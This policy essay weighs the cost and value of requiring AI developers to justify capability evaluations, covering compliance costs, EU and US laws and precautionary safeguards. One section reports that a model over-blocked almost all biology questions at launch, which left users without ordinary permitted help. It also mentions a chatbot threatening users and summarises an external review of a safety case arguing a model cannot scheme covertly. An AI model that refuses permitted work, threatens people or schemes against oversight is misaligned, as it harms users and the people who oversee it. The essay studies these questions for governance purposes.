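Answer keys can also be wrong, and they become less reliable as models catch up with the people who write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, got 49 right. Its score was lower at first because it appeared to have made errors on several more problems. When the organisers went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions to those problems, and after these were corrected, all of Astra's answers to them were right.

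If this had been a threshold claim about expert-level physics, the original key would have understated the model's ability, which is the dangerous kind of error when a developer wants to show that a model is below a threshold. A required document probably would not have caught the mistakes, because the developer would have written, truthfully, that leading experts had supplied the answers. The organisers caught them by taking the model's disagreement seriously. A rule could require experts to recheck the key whenever a strong model contradicts it. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can never lower a score, so it suits a claim that a model is below a threshold but would favour a company advertising its model's abilities. Chandra and colleagues also ran each system only once on each version of the test, and they warn that a second run could give somewhat different results.

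### Written arguments that exposed their own gaps

In a few cases people have written the argument out and learned something from it. *AgentStripes* (2026) introduces a rating of how mature an AI agent is, with levels for different uses. *AgentStripes* applies the four steps to its own rating and acknowledges that it has evidence for only parts of scoring and generalisation. It has not yet shown that a low level reflects missing safeguards rather than missing paperwork, or that the levels support the decisions people might base on them. A user who saw only the level would not know this. The researchers had little to lose by disclosing these gaps, and a company whose product launch depends on the rating may be less forthcoming.

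It also matters who does the checking. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Without these facts, readers can't tell whether a review was tough or friendly.

The supporters' clearest example is an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, meaning a model covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had argued that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how the reviewers divided this argument into branches, examined them separately and then criticised each other's findings. They judged the main claim broader than the evidence supported and recommended narrowing it.

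They also found a fault in the argument's logic, which treated a model as safe if it lacked either situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is under test) or stealth. The reviewers said a model with awareness but no stealth could still cause severe harm, so DeepMind should have to show that both were missing. They added that a real deployment might supply some of what the model lacked, for instance by leaking information about its surroundings, which would make the thresholds lower than DeepMind claimed. Reviewers can raise these objections without running the model because they concern DeepMind's reasoning, which a score alone would not have shown.

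## Paperwork costs and the advantage of large firms

Few people understand both AI and safety arguments, and outside reviews like the one of DeepMind's safety case take up their time. Critics of requiring written validity arguments think the requirement would waste that time and that small companies would feel the expense most. They argued this at length in 2025, when industry groups were lobbying over drafts of the EU's Code of Practice.

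### What companies objected to in the EU Code

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, included a "model-specific adequacy assessment". Four weeks after notifying the authorities of a new model with systemic risk, a developer would have had to submit forecasts of its capabilities, a list of potential risks and plans for assessing and reducing them. One industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to remove this requirement, calling it "overly prescriptive" and saying it overlapped with more effective measures. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry on April 8, 2025.

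Microsoft's complaint was mostly about timing. Four weeks after notification, most models would still be in training, so the document would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture of model reliability". The developer would then have to repeat the information in its report to the AI Office at release. Microsoft also said that risk management resources are finite, so each overlapping document uses staff time that could go to testing. It opposed compulsory outside assessment for a similar reason, arguing that few experts can assess these risks in a model and that the criteria for showing that their tests are valid are still under development.

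The drafters dropped the early assessment. Under the final text, a developer reviews its overall safety framework at least once a year and justifies its decision on each model in the release report. Microsoft had suggested moving the useful parts of the early assessment into the framework and the report, and it later signed the Code. Its submission is therefore good evidence against making developers write the same argument twice or before they have results, but weaker evidence against requiring a single argument after the scores are available.

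Other groups objected more broadly. In its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco, an association of about 1,000 internet companies, asked for a longer deadline for the early assessment and warned that staffing rules for evaluation teams, such as expecting members to have a PhD, would be hard on small firms. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) complained of a "high compliance burden" from impractical reporting duties. Twelve digital associations made a similar complaint in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

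The Business Software Alliance welcomed the final version as more flexible (BSA, 2025). CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include some of the largest technology companies, still called it a "disproportionate burden" in *AI Act* (2025). None of these statements included an estimate of the cost.

Joshua Clymer, who researches safety cases for AI, sees value in them and thinks developers could already write comprehensive ones, but that "publishing them is more work than it's worth". In industries such as nuclear power, people write hundreds of pages and the review is very slow, and Clymer thinks Americans have good reason not to want that friction in AI. Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making the researchers who write them think more clearly, and prefers risk reports for now, partly because they take less work.

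If Clymer is right, a company gets most of the benefit from writing an internal draft, and much of the cost comes from preparing that draft for outsiders. The DeepMind example fits this only partly, because outside reviewers were the ones who found that the claim was too broad. Requiring companies to show the argument to a regulator or a few reviewers, without publishing it, would keep some of the benefit of outside review at a lower cost.

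### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose a validity file costs $2 million, whatever the size of the developer. That would be 10 percent of a $20 million annual budget but 0.1 percent of a $2 billion one. If the small company has 100,000 customers, it has to recover $20 from each, while a rival with 100 million customers has to recover two cents. The small company must charge more, accept a lower profit or stay out of the market. The file may be equally useful in both cases, but the large company gains an advantage that has nothing to do with the quality of its model.

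Large firms have less of an advantage if the cost grows with the number of models or the danger they pose. A large developer that releases ten models a year and needs a new file for each would pay $20 million, or 1 percent of its budget. That is still a tenth of the small company's share, and the large developer can probably reuse much of the work from one file in the next.

Whether this matters depends on how large the real cost is compared with the other costs of building a model.

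### What compliance is likely to cost

The estimate most relevant to advanced models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's adopted draft of the AI Act, which it chose because it was the strictest version under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The table adds up these costs and compares them with the investment needed to build the model.

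| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Cost as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules, but its figures support the critics' point that compliance takes a larger share of a smaller developer's investment. From the first row to the last, investment rises about 33-fold while compliance costs rise by only 72 percent, so the smaller developer's share is 19 times as large. Even that share is small, however, and a company that can find €61 million for a model at 10²⁴ operations is unlikely to give up because of another €0.8 million.

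The estimate is rough. It combines public data, interviews and costs from other regulated industries, and it counts only work beyond the testing that companies already did in 2023. It also assumes that every developer has staff costs of €41 million a year, based on half of OpenAI's payroll in 2022. A start-up with a payroll of €5 million that trained a model with 10²⁴ operations would have invested about €24 million, and the same compliance bill would equal 3.4 percent of that investment.

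Other estimated percentages are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense, or as much as €400,000 for some types. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the same figures and adds that such costs give companies a reason to try to get around the Act. The 17 percent estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had rules for general-purpose models, so it concerns particular applications, such as software for screening job applicants.

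The gap between 17 percent and 0.07 percent comes mostly from dividing the cost by project budgets of different sizes. A bill of €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project and 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one. It is therefore a mistake to cite the higher figure against a rule for the largest models, or the lower one in favour of a rule for all developers.

None of these estimates isolates the cost of a validity argument. Stating the assumptions behind a test is probably cheap, since The Future Society put the cost of technical documentation for a high-risk system at only €20,000 to €30,000. Gathering evidence for the assumptions can cost far more, especially for extrapolation, the step from test scores to the real world. If 100 novices did laboratory work full-time for eight weeks in a trial, half of them with the model's help, their time alone would cost $1.6 million at $50 an hour,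 about as much as the whole compliance bill in the last row of the table. Software could make the writing cheaper still, as *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* suggests, but it wouldn't reduce the hours novices spend in the laboratory.

Outside testing also takes time from the developer's own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer evaluations need employees to oversee them and can interfere with release schedules. Safeguards against leaks also need experienced staff, whom a company may not have. Common standards and a single liaison could reduce this burden by shortening negotiations over terms. These fixes would probably help small developers most, since they have the fewest people to spare.

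### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can favour large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after that date. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Firms owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

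In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. This shows that a general compliance duty can drive out small products and deter new ones, though it doesn't show that large firms took over.

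These findings apply only partly to AI. The privacy law covered firms of nearly every size, including app makers with almost no revenue, while the American laws on frontier models and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply only above certain thresholds. The studies are therefore a better guide to a law requiring validity arguments from every AI developer than to one with a similar threshold. Neither study isolates the fixed cost of paperwork. Websites may have dropped small vendors because they trusted large ones to comply, which would hurt small firms even if the paperwork cost little.

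### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use the same thresholds. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and both reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the revenue threshold in an amendment that Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The earlier version of New York's law identified large developers by their computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

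For a company just above the revenue threshold, the hypothetical $2 million file would cost 0.4 percent of revenue, and even ten files a year would cost 4 percent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects the few developers covered to be able to bear the cost of full safety cases, because building the most advanced models takes so much money and expertise.

A smaller developer, above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold, still has to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

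A revenue threshold is a poor measure of danger, however, because the risk to the public depends on the model and its safeguards and has little to do with the developer's sales. A laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could train a model as capable as any and still avoid the heavier duties, even though it could easily pay for a validity file. If legislators added a validity requirement, they could instead apply it to any developer that spends above a set amount on training.

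Morrison Foerster reports that the New York amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the paperwork cost $2 million and the fine were $1 million, a company would save money by skipping the paperwork, unless it feared for its reputation or expected to be caught repeatedly.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold may soon stop singling out the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for companies to contest their classification, or consider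 measures other than computing power.

Cheaper hardware would also raise compliance's share of the investment in The Future Society's table. If hardware and energy costs fell tenfold while salaries stayed the same, a model at the EU threshold would need an investment of about €61 million instead of €234 million. Compliance would still cost about €1 million, so its share would rise from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. A fixed threshold therefore becomes harder on small firms as hardware gets cheaper, even without new duties.

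The Code lets small and medium-sized firms, and those somewhat larger, give less detail in their reports where their size and capacity require it. Any signatory may write one report for several models if it can't explain the risk assessment for one without the others, and it need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Anthropic's policy goes further in a footnote to its recommendations for the whole industry. Under that footnote, one analysis could cover a broad category of models without a new one for each release, and whoever decides which developers must provide an analysis should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

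Large companies have not always supported such relief. Six months before it called the final Code a disproportionate burden, CCIA Europe (2024) objected to a draft that treated smaller and larger developers differently, arguing that EU legislators had already rejected the idea. The objection was about legal authority, but it would have denied small developers an advantage over some of CCIA Europe's own members.

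### How costs can still reach small firms

A start-up may fine-tune a model that someone else trained, adapting it with a little further training. In March 2025 eco warned that the AI Act might treat many such firms as providers of a new model, which could affect far more businesses than legislators had expected. The Commission responded that July with guidelines under which a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained at the EU threshold, that means about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Buying enough hardware and energy for that would have cost roughly €64 million at The Future Society's prices, so few small firms will become providers by accident.

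The American laws are less clear at first, because their computing threshold includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A start-up that slightly adapted a free model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore have a model above the threshold. But California counts someone as a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the start-up did not. In New York the question is whether the start-up has "trained" a frontier model, the word that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* uses to summarise the definition. A court would probably reach the same result there, since the amendment was meant to match California's law, and a small firm would be below the revenue threshold anyway.

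Contracts are a more plausible way for these costs to reach small companies. A developer's argument that its model is safe may assume that customers won't remove its safeguards or connect it to certain laboratory tools. To keep that assumption true, the developer might write restrictions into its contracts, monitor its customers or require them to document how they use the model. A small company building a biology product could then bear part of the cost of a duty that the law places on the developer. Large customers might also ask every supplier for a validity file because they can't tell which suppliers need one. Websites did something similar when they dropped small vendors after the privacy law. These are predictions about AI, though, and the costs would depend on how much the developer asked for.

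Legislators could also lower the thresholds. The Future Society recommended binding requirements at 10²⁴ operations, and some proposals during the EU negotiations went as low as 10²¹. At that scale the investment would be a small fraction of the amounts in the table, and a file with the same fixed cost could become a serious barrier. A validity requirement that is easy to defend at 10²⁶ operations might therefore need to be much lighter, or dropped, at 10²³.

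### Deciding how much proof to require

EU law already has a test for whether a burden is justified, called the principle of proportionality. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) explains how it applies to AI testing. A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim at least somewhat effectively and the regulator applies it consistently. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators lack methods for applying this test to model evaluations, so they may demand too little or too much.

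The biology test described at the beginning has 200 questions and a threshold of 60 percent. If a model scored 12 percent, sampling error would not be a concern, because the 95 percent interval would run from about 7.5 to 16.5 percent. Poor elicitation might be, because better elicitation raised one model's result from 5 to 100 percent on a set of Meta's cyber tests. A short file would be suitable if it reported the score, described a serious attempt to raise it with tools and repeated tries, and named the changes that would require a new test. If the best attempt reached only 20 percent, a full file with a laboratory trial would probably fail the necessity test, because the short file would support the same decision almost as well for far less money.

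Now suppose the model scores 58 percent and the developer wants to release it without extra safeguards. The interval runs from 51 to 65, so the decision could easily be wrong, and a file that examines elicitation and the link to laboratory work is suitable. The file is less clearly necessary, because the developer could adopt the safeguards instead, as Anthropic did when it began acting as though its models had crossed its weapons threshold. A regulator could offer a choice between the safeguards and the full file. The developer would pay for the file only if it expected to gain more than the file's cost by going without the safeguards.

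Whether a full file is worth its cost depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose the model scoring 58 has a 30 percent chance of being truly dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If a full file would catch the mistake one time in three, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.0001 × $1 trillion ÷ 3, or $10 million, which is five times the cost of a $2 million file. If the model scoring 12 has only a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected benefit falls to about $170,000, which would justify a short file but not a full one.

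These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the benefit for the model near the threshold would be $100,000, and the full file would fail as well. People who disagree about the cost of validity arguments may mostly disagree about the size of the danger. The legal test favors upholding a measure, since a measure fails only if its burden *clearly* outweighs its benefit, and regulators have some discretion when the evidence is complex.

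Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar scale for outside testing. For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators might only need to query the model. If a release decision depends on their results, they might need full access to the model's internals. A regulator could use the same levels to set the length of the file, though it would have to check the elicitation before accepting that a score is far from the threshold.

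The hardest case for this approach is a small developer whose model scores close to a dangerous threshold. The public needs as much evidence from it as from a large company, but producing that evidence may take a tenth of the developer's budget. The Code allows it to submit less detail, which removes the information a reviewer most needs. Sharing the cost would be better. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and several small developers could use the same laboratory trial to learn whether scores on a written test predict how much a model helps in practice. A government could also pay for the trial and publish a summary of the result, so that each developer would only have to show that its own model was tested properly.

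## Whether waiting for validity evidence delays precautions

A laboratory trial that links test scores to real danger takes months and money, and the model may be in public use throughout. Some people who want stricter rules on AI therefore distrust demands for validity evidence. If a regulator has to prove what a score means before acting on it, the developer can keep disputing the proof while the risk grows.

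### The argument against waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the general case that waiting for evidence delays precautions. It responds to several calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

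Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and no data exists on unprecedented harms before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986. Industries have also used uncertainty to delay precautions. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five members of Bommasani's group had industry ties that their article did not disclose.

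This history shows that people can use calls for more evidence as a delaying tactic, but not how often they do. The main examples (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change) all involved real dangers, and a fair count would also include alarms that proved false. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by making them register models or document risks. They argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. For substantive rules, they accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to wait.

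A duty to write a validity argument is a process rule, similar to several of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as internal and independent risk assessments. They also want courts to be able to compare different developers' documents. Without a requirement, they say, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn that a jury may end up seeing an engineer's email about a flaw. Their argument therefore supports requiring developers to write validity arguments, but it counts against requiring a regulator to complete one before acting.

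Advocates of evidence-based policy can reply that they meant their high standard only for highly committal measures. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The two sides really disagree about safeguards that restrict a model, which are substantive rules. The appeal to history doesn't settle much about those safeguards, and calculating their costs and risks helps more.

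### When a precaution is worth its cost

If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm H that otherwise has probability p, its expected saving is p × H, so it is worth its cost when p is greater than C/H. For a $20 million safeguard against a $10 billion harm, the break-even probability is 0.2 percent. A civil court typically requires a claim to be more likely than not, a threshold 250 times as high. A regulator held to that standard would not act at a probability of 40 percent, when the expected loss was $4 billion.

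The break-even probability rises with the cost of the precaution. If keeping a flagship model off the market cost the developer and its users $2 billion, the probability of the same harm would have to exceed 20 percent to justify the precaution. Bommasani's group is therefore right that heavier commitments need better evidence. The break-even probability also rises if the safeguard works badly. A $20 million safeguard that stops only a quarter of attacks averts a quarter of the harm, so the probability would have to exceed 0.8 percent.

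The rule leaves out several considerations or obscures them within C and H. At a probability of 1 in 500, the safeguard is unnecessary 499 times out of 500. The arithmetic accounts for this only if C includes every loss a false alarm causes, and much of that loss falls on users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. Its stated alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut these handovers by about 85 percent in its tests and made them much rarer for everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. If scientists find a treatment later as a result, that delay belongs in C, and nobody can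 reliably estimate its size.

Another omission is the value of waiting for information. Suppose there is a 0.3 percent chance that a model is dangerous, in which case it will cause the $10 billion harm at some point in the next year. A safeguard costs $20 million a year, and a three-month test would show whether the model is dangerous. Keeping the safeguard all year without testing costs $20 million. Leaving the model unprotected during the test costs about $7.5 million in expected harm. Using the safeguard during the test, then switching it off if the model is safe, costs about $5 million. The test is therefore worth running, but with the safeguard on. This conclusion changes if the precaution is hard to reverse, or if three months of it costs more than $7.5 million.

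The inputs are disputed. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. AI-enabled biological attacks raise a similar difficulty because, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes, none has happened yet. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research institute GovAI, tries to address this by combining several sources of evidence to estimate how particular AI abilities would change the risk. Without such estimates, anyone can justify any precaution by choosing a large enough H. If H is $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the break-even probability for the $20 million safeguard falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000.

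### Anthropic's 2025 safeguards and the trial that followed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the protections unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer make a good enough case for that. The protections included classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block help with weapons) and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also saw a benefit in developing and refining the protections before it needed them, which the C/H rule leaves out.

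The later tests were inconclusive. In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy that year, wrote in a personal capacity that there was still no compelling evidence of high risk after more than nine months, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. He concluded that there may be a vast gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high, and he expected developers to spend a long time in that gap.

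Karnofsky was probably referring to the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, though he didn't name it. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advised on the design but had no authority over it. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and involved 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They worked on tasks modelled on the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A group of 76 had internet access, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

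Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be chance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to pool the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

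The result was inconclusive partly because the work was so hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model during the eight-week trial, and the results came out about six months after it ended.

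Even a precise result would not have settled whether the safeguards were worthwhile, because that also depends on how likely an attack is without AI and how much damage it would do. Suppose novices without AI have a 0.1 percent chance each year of carrying out an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and that AI multiplies this chance by 1.42, the trial's central estimate. The extra expected harm is 0.001 × 0.42 × $10 billion, or $4.2 million a year, which is less than the $20 million that the safeguard costs. At 2.62, the top of the range, it is $16.2 million, still less than the cost. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguard is worthwhile at either estimate. The 0.1 percent is invented, and success at laboratory tasks is only a proxy for the chance of an attack.

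Later evidence about stronger models was more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, according to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the company said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases, all involving scientists. These cases show that people ask for such help, but not that the help would have produced a weapon. They also don't prove that Opus 4 was dangerous in 2025. But if Anthropic had waited for a finding like the one in June 2026, it would have started its safeguards 13 months later than it did.

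Announcing a precaution doesn't guarantee that it works. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access, and a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. A regulator who took the announcement as proof of protection would have been wrong for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. That is some reassurance, though the search may have missed cases.

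### Precautionary classifications since 2025

OpenAI took the same approach two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this ability and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI gave the same reason for classifying the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

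The scores did not require this decision. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had placed only on the cusp of the threshold. The agent's extra tools may have justified the change, but a rule that safeguards begin only when a score rises would not have led to it.

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* describes the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area, again without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

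Anthropic has since done something similar at a higher threshold, for models that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach it, though this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version, Claude Fable 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, also concludes that Mythos 5.1 probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but finds that this conclusion depends heavily on the subjective judgment of a few experts.

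All these companies acted on the claim that they couldn't rule out a danger. A company could support that claim in a page or two by setting out what it tested, how the model did and why the result leaves the question open. The companies also chose the precaution themselves. A developer that disagreed with a regulator could use the same inconclusive evidence to argue that nobody had shown its model to be dangerous.

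### A government order without written reasons

In June 2026 the US government acted quickly and without published proof. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company responded by shutting off the models for everyone. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

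The concern was that people might bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking skills. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. By then, every user had been without both models for more than two weeks.

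The government didn't wait too long for proof, but without a public explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether its order was a false alarm or what Anthropic would have to show to get it lifted. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process was set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The delay objection is a good reason to let a regulator act before the evidence is complete, but the regulator should still give its reasons, which need take no longer to write than the order itself.

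SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, expects similar improvisation to be worse in biology, because dangerous ability there will probably emerge gradually, with no single clear threshold. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, likewise wants clear triggers for action before a crisis.

### Four rules for unclear evidence

A trigger still needs a rule for unclear evidence. The most important choices are who has to prove the case and whether the safeguard applies during the dispute. The table compares four rules for a dispute assumed to last nine months, about as long as Anthropic had gone without an answer when Karnofsky wrote. It uses the figures from the waiting example, a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and a 0.3 percent chance of a $10 billion harm within the year.

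| Rule | Protection during the dispute | Safeguard cost, wasted if the alarm is false | Expected harm while unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove danger to impose a safeguard | None | $0 | $22.5 million |
| The developer must prove safety to avoid one, but may release the model first | None | $0, then $20 million a year if the proof fails | $22.5 million |
| The safeguard applies until a reviewer accepts the developer's argument | Full | $15 million | $0 |
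| The safeguard applies until a three-month deadline, then lapses without a decision | Three months | $5 million | $15 million |

The delay objection defeats the rule that a regulator must prove danger before requiring precautions. The rule's whole appeal is that it avoids unnecessary precautions when an alarm is false, but the developer gains from every month of argument. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the proof may never come. To show that a model can help build a weapon, testers would need evidence from nearly the whole process, which they can't ethically run, while a developer can deny it by pointing to one missing step.

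The post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes earlier triggers based on things a company can measure, such as how much faster people finish a laboratory task with the model's help. Once a model reached a trigger, the company would have to justify not adding protection.

Making the developer prove safety doesn't prevent delay if the model can go on sale during the review. If the regulator needs nine months to reject a bad argument, the public is as exposed as under the first rule. For some risks, proving safety may be impossible, as Barnett and Thiergart argue about models acting on their own, and the developer of a harmless model would then pay $20 million a year indefinitely. The wording of the threshold also matters, because it determines what the developer has to disprove. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic's August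 2026 report narrowed its definition for novel weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, leaving out other ways it might help.

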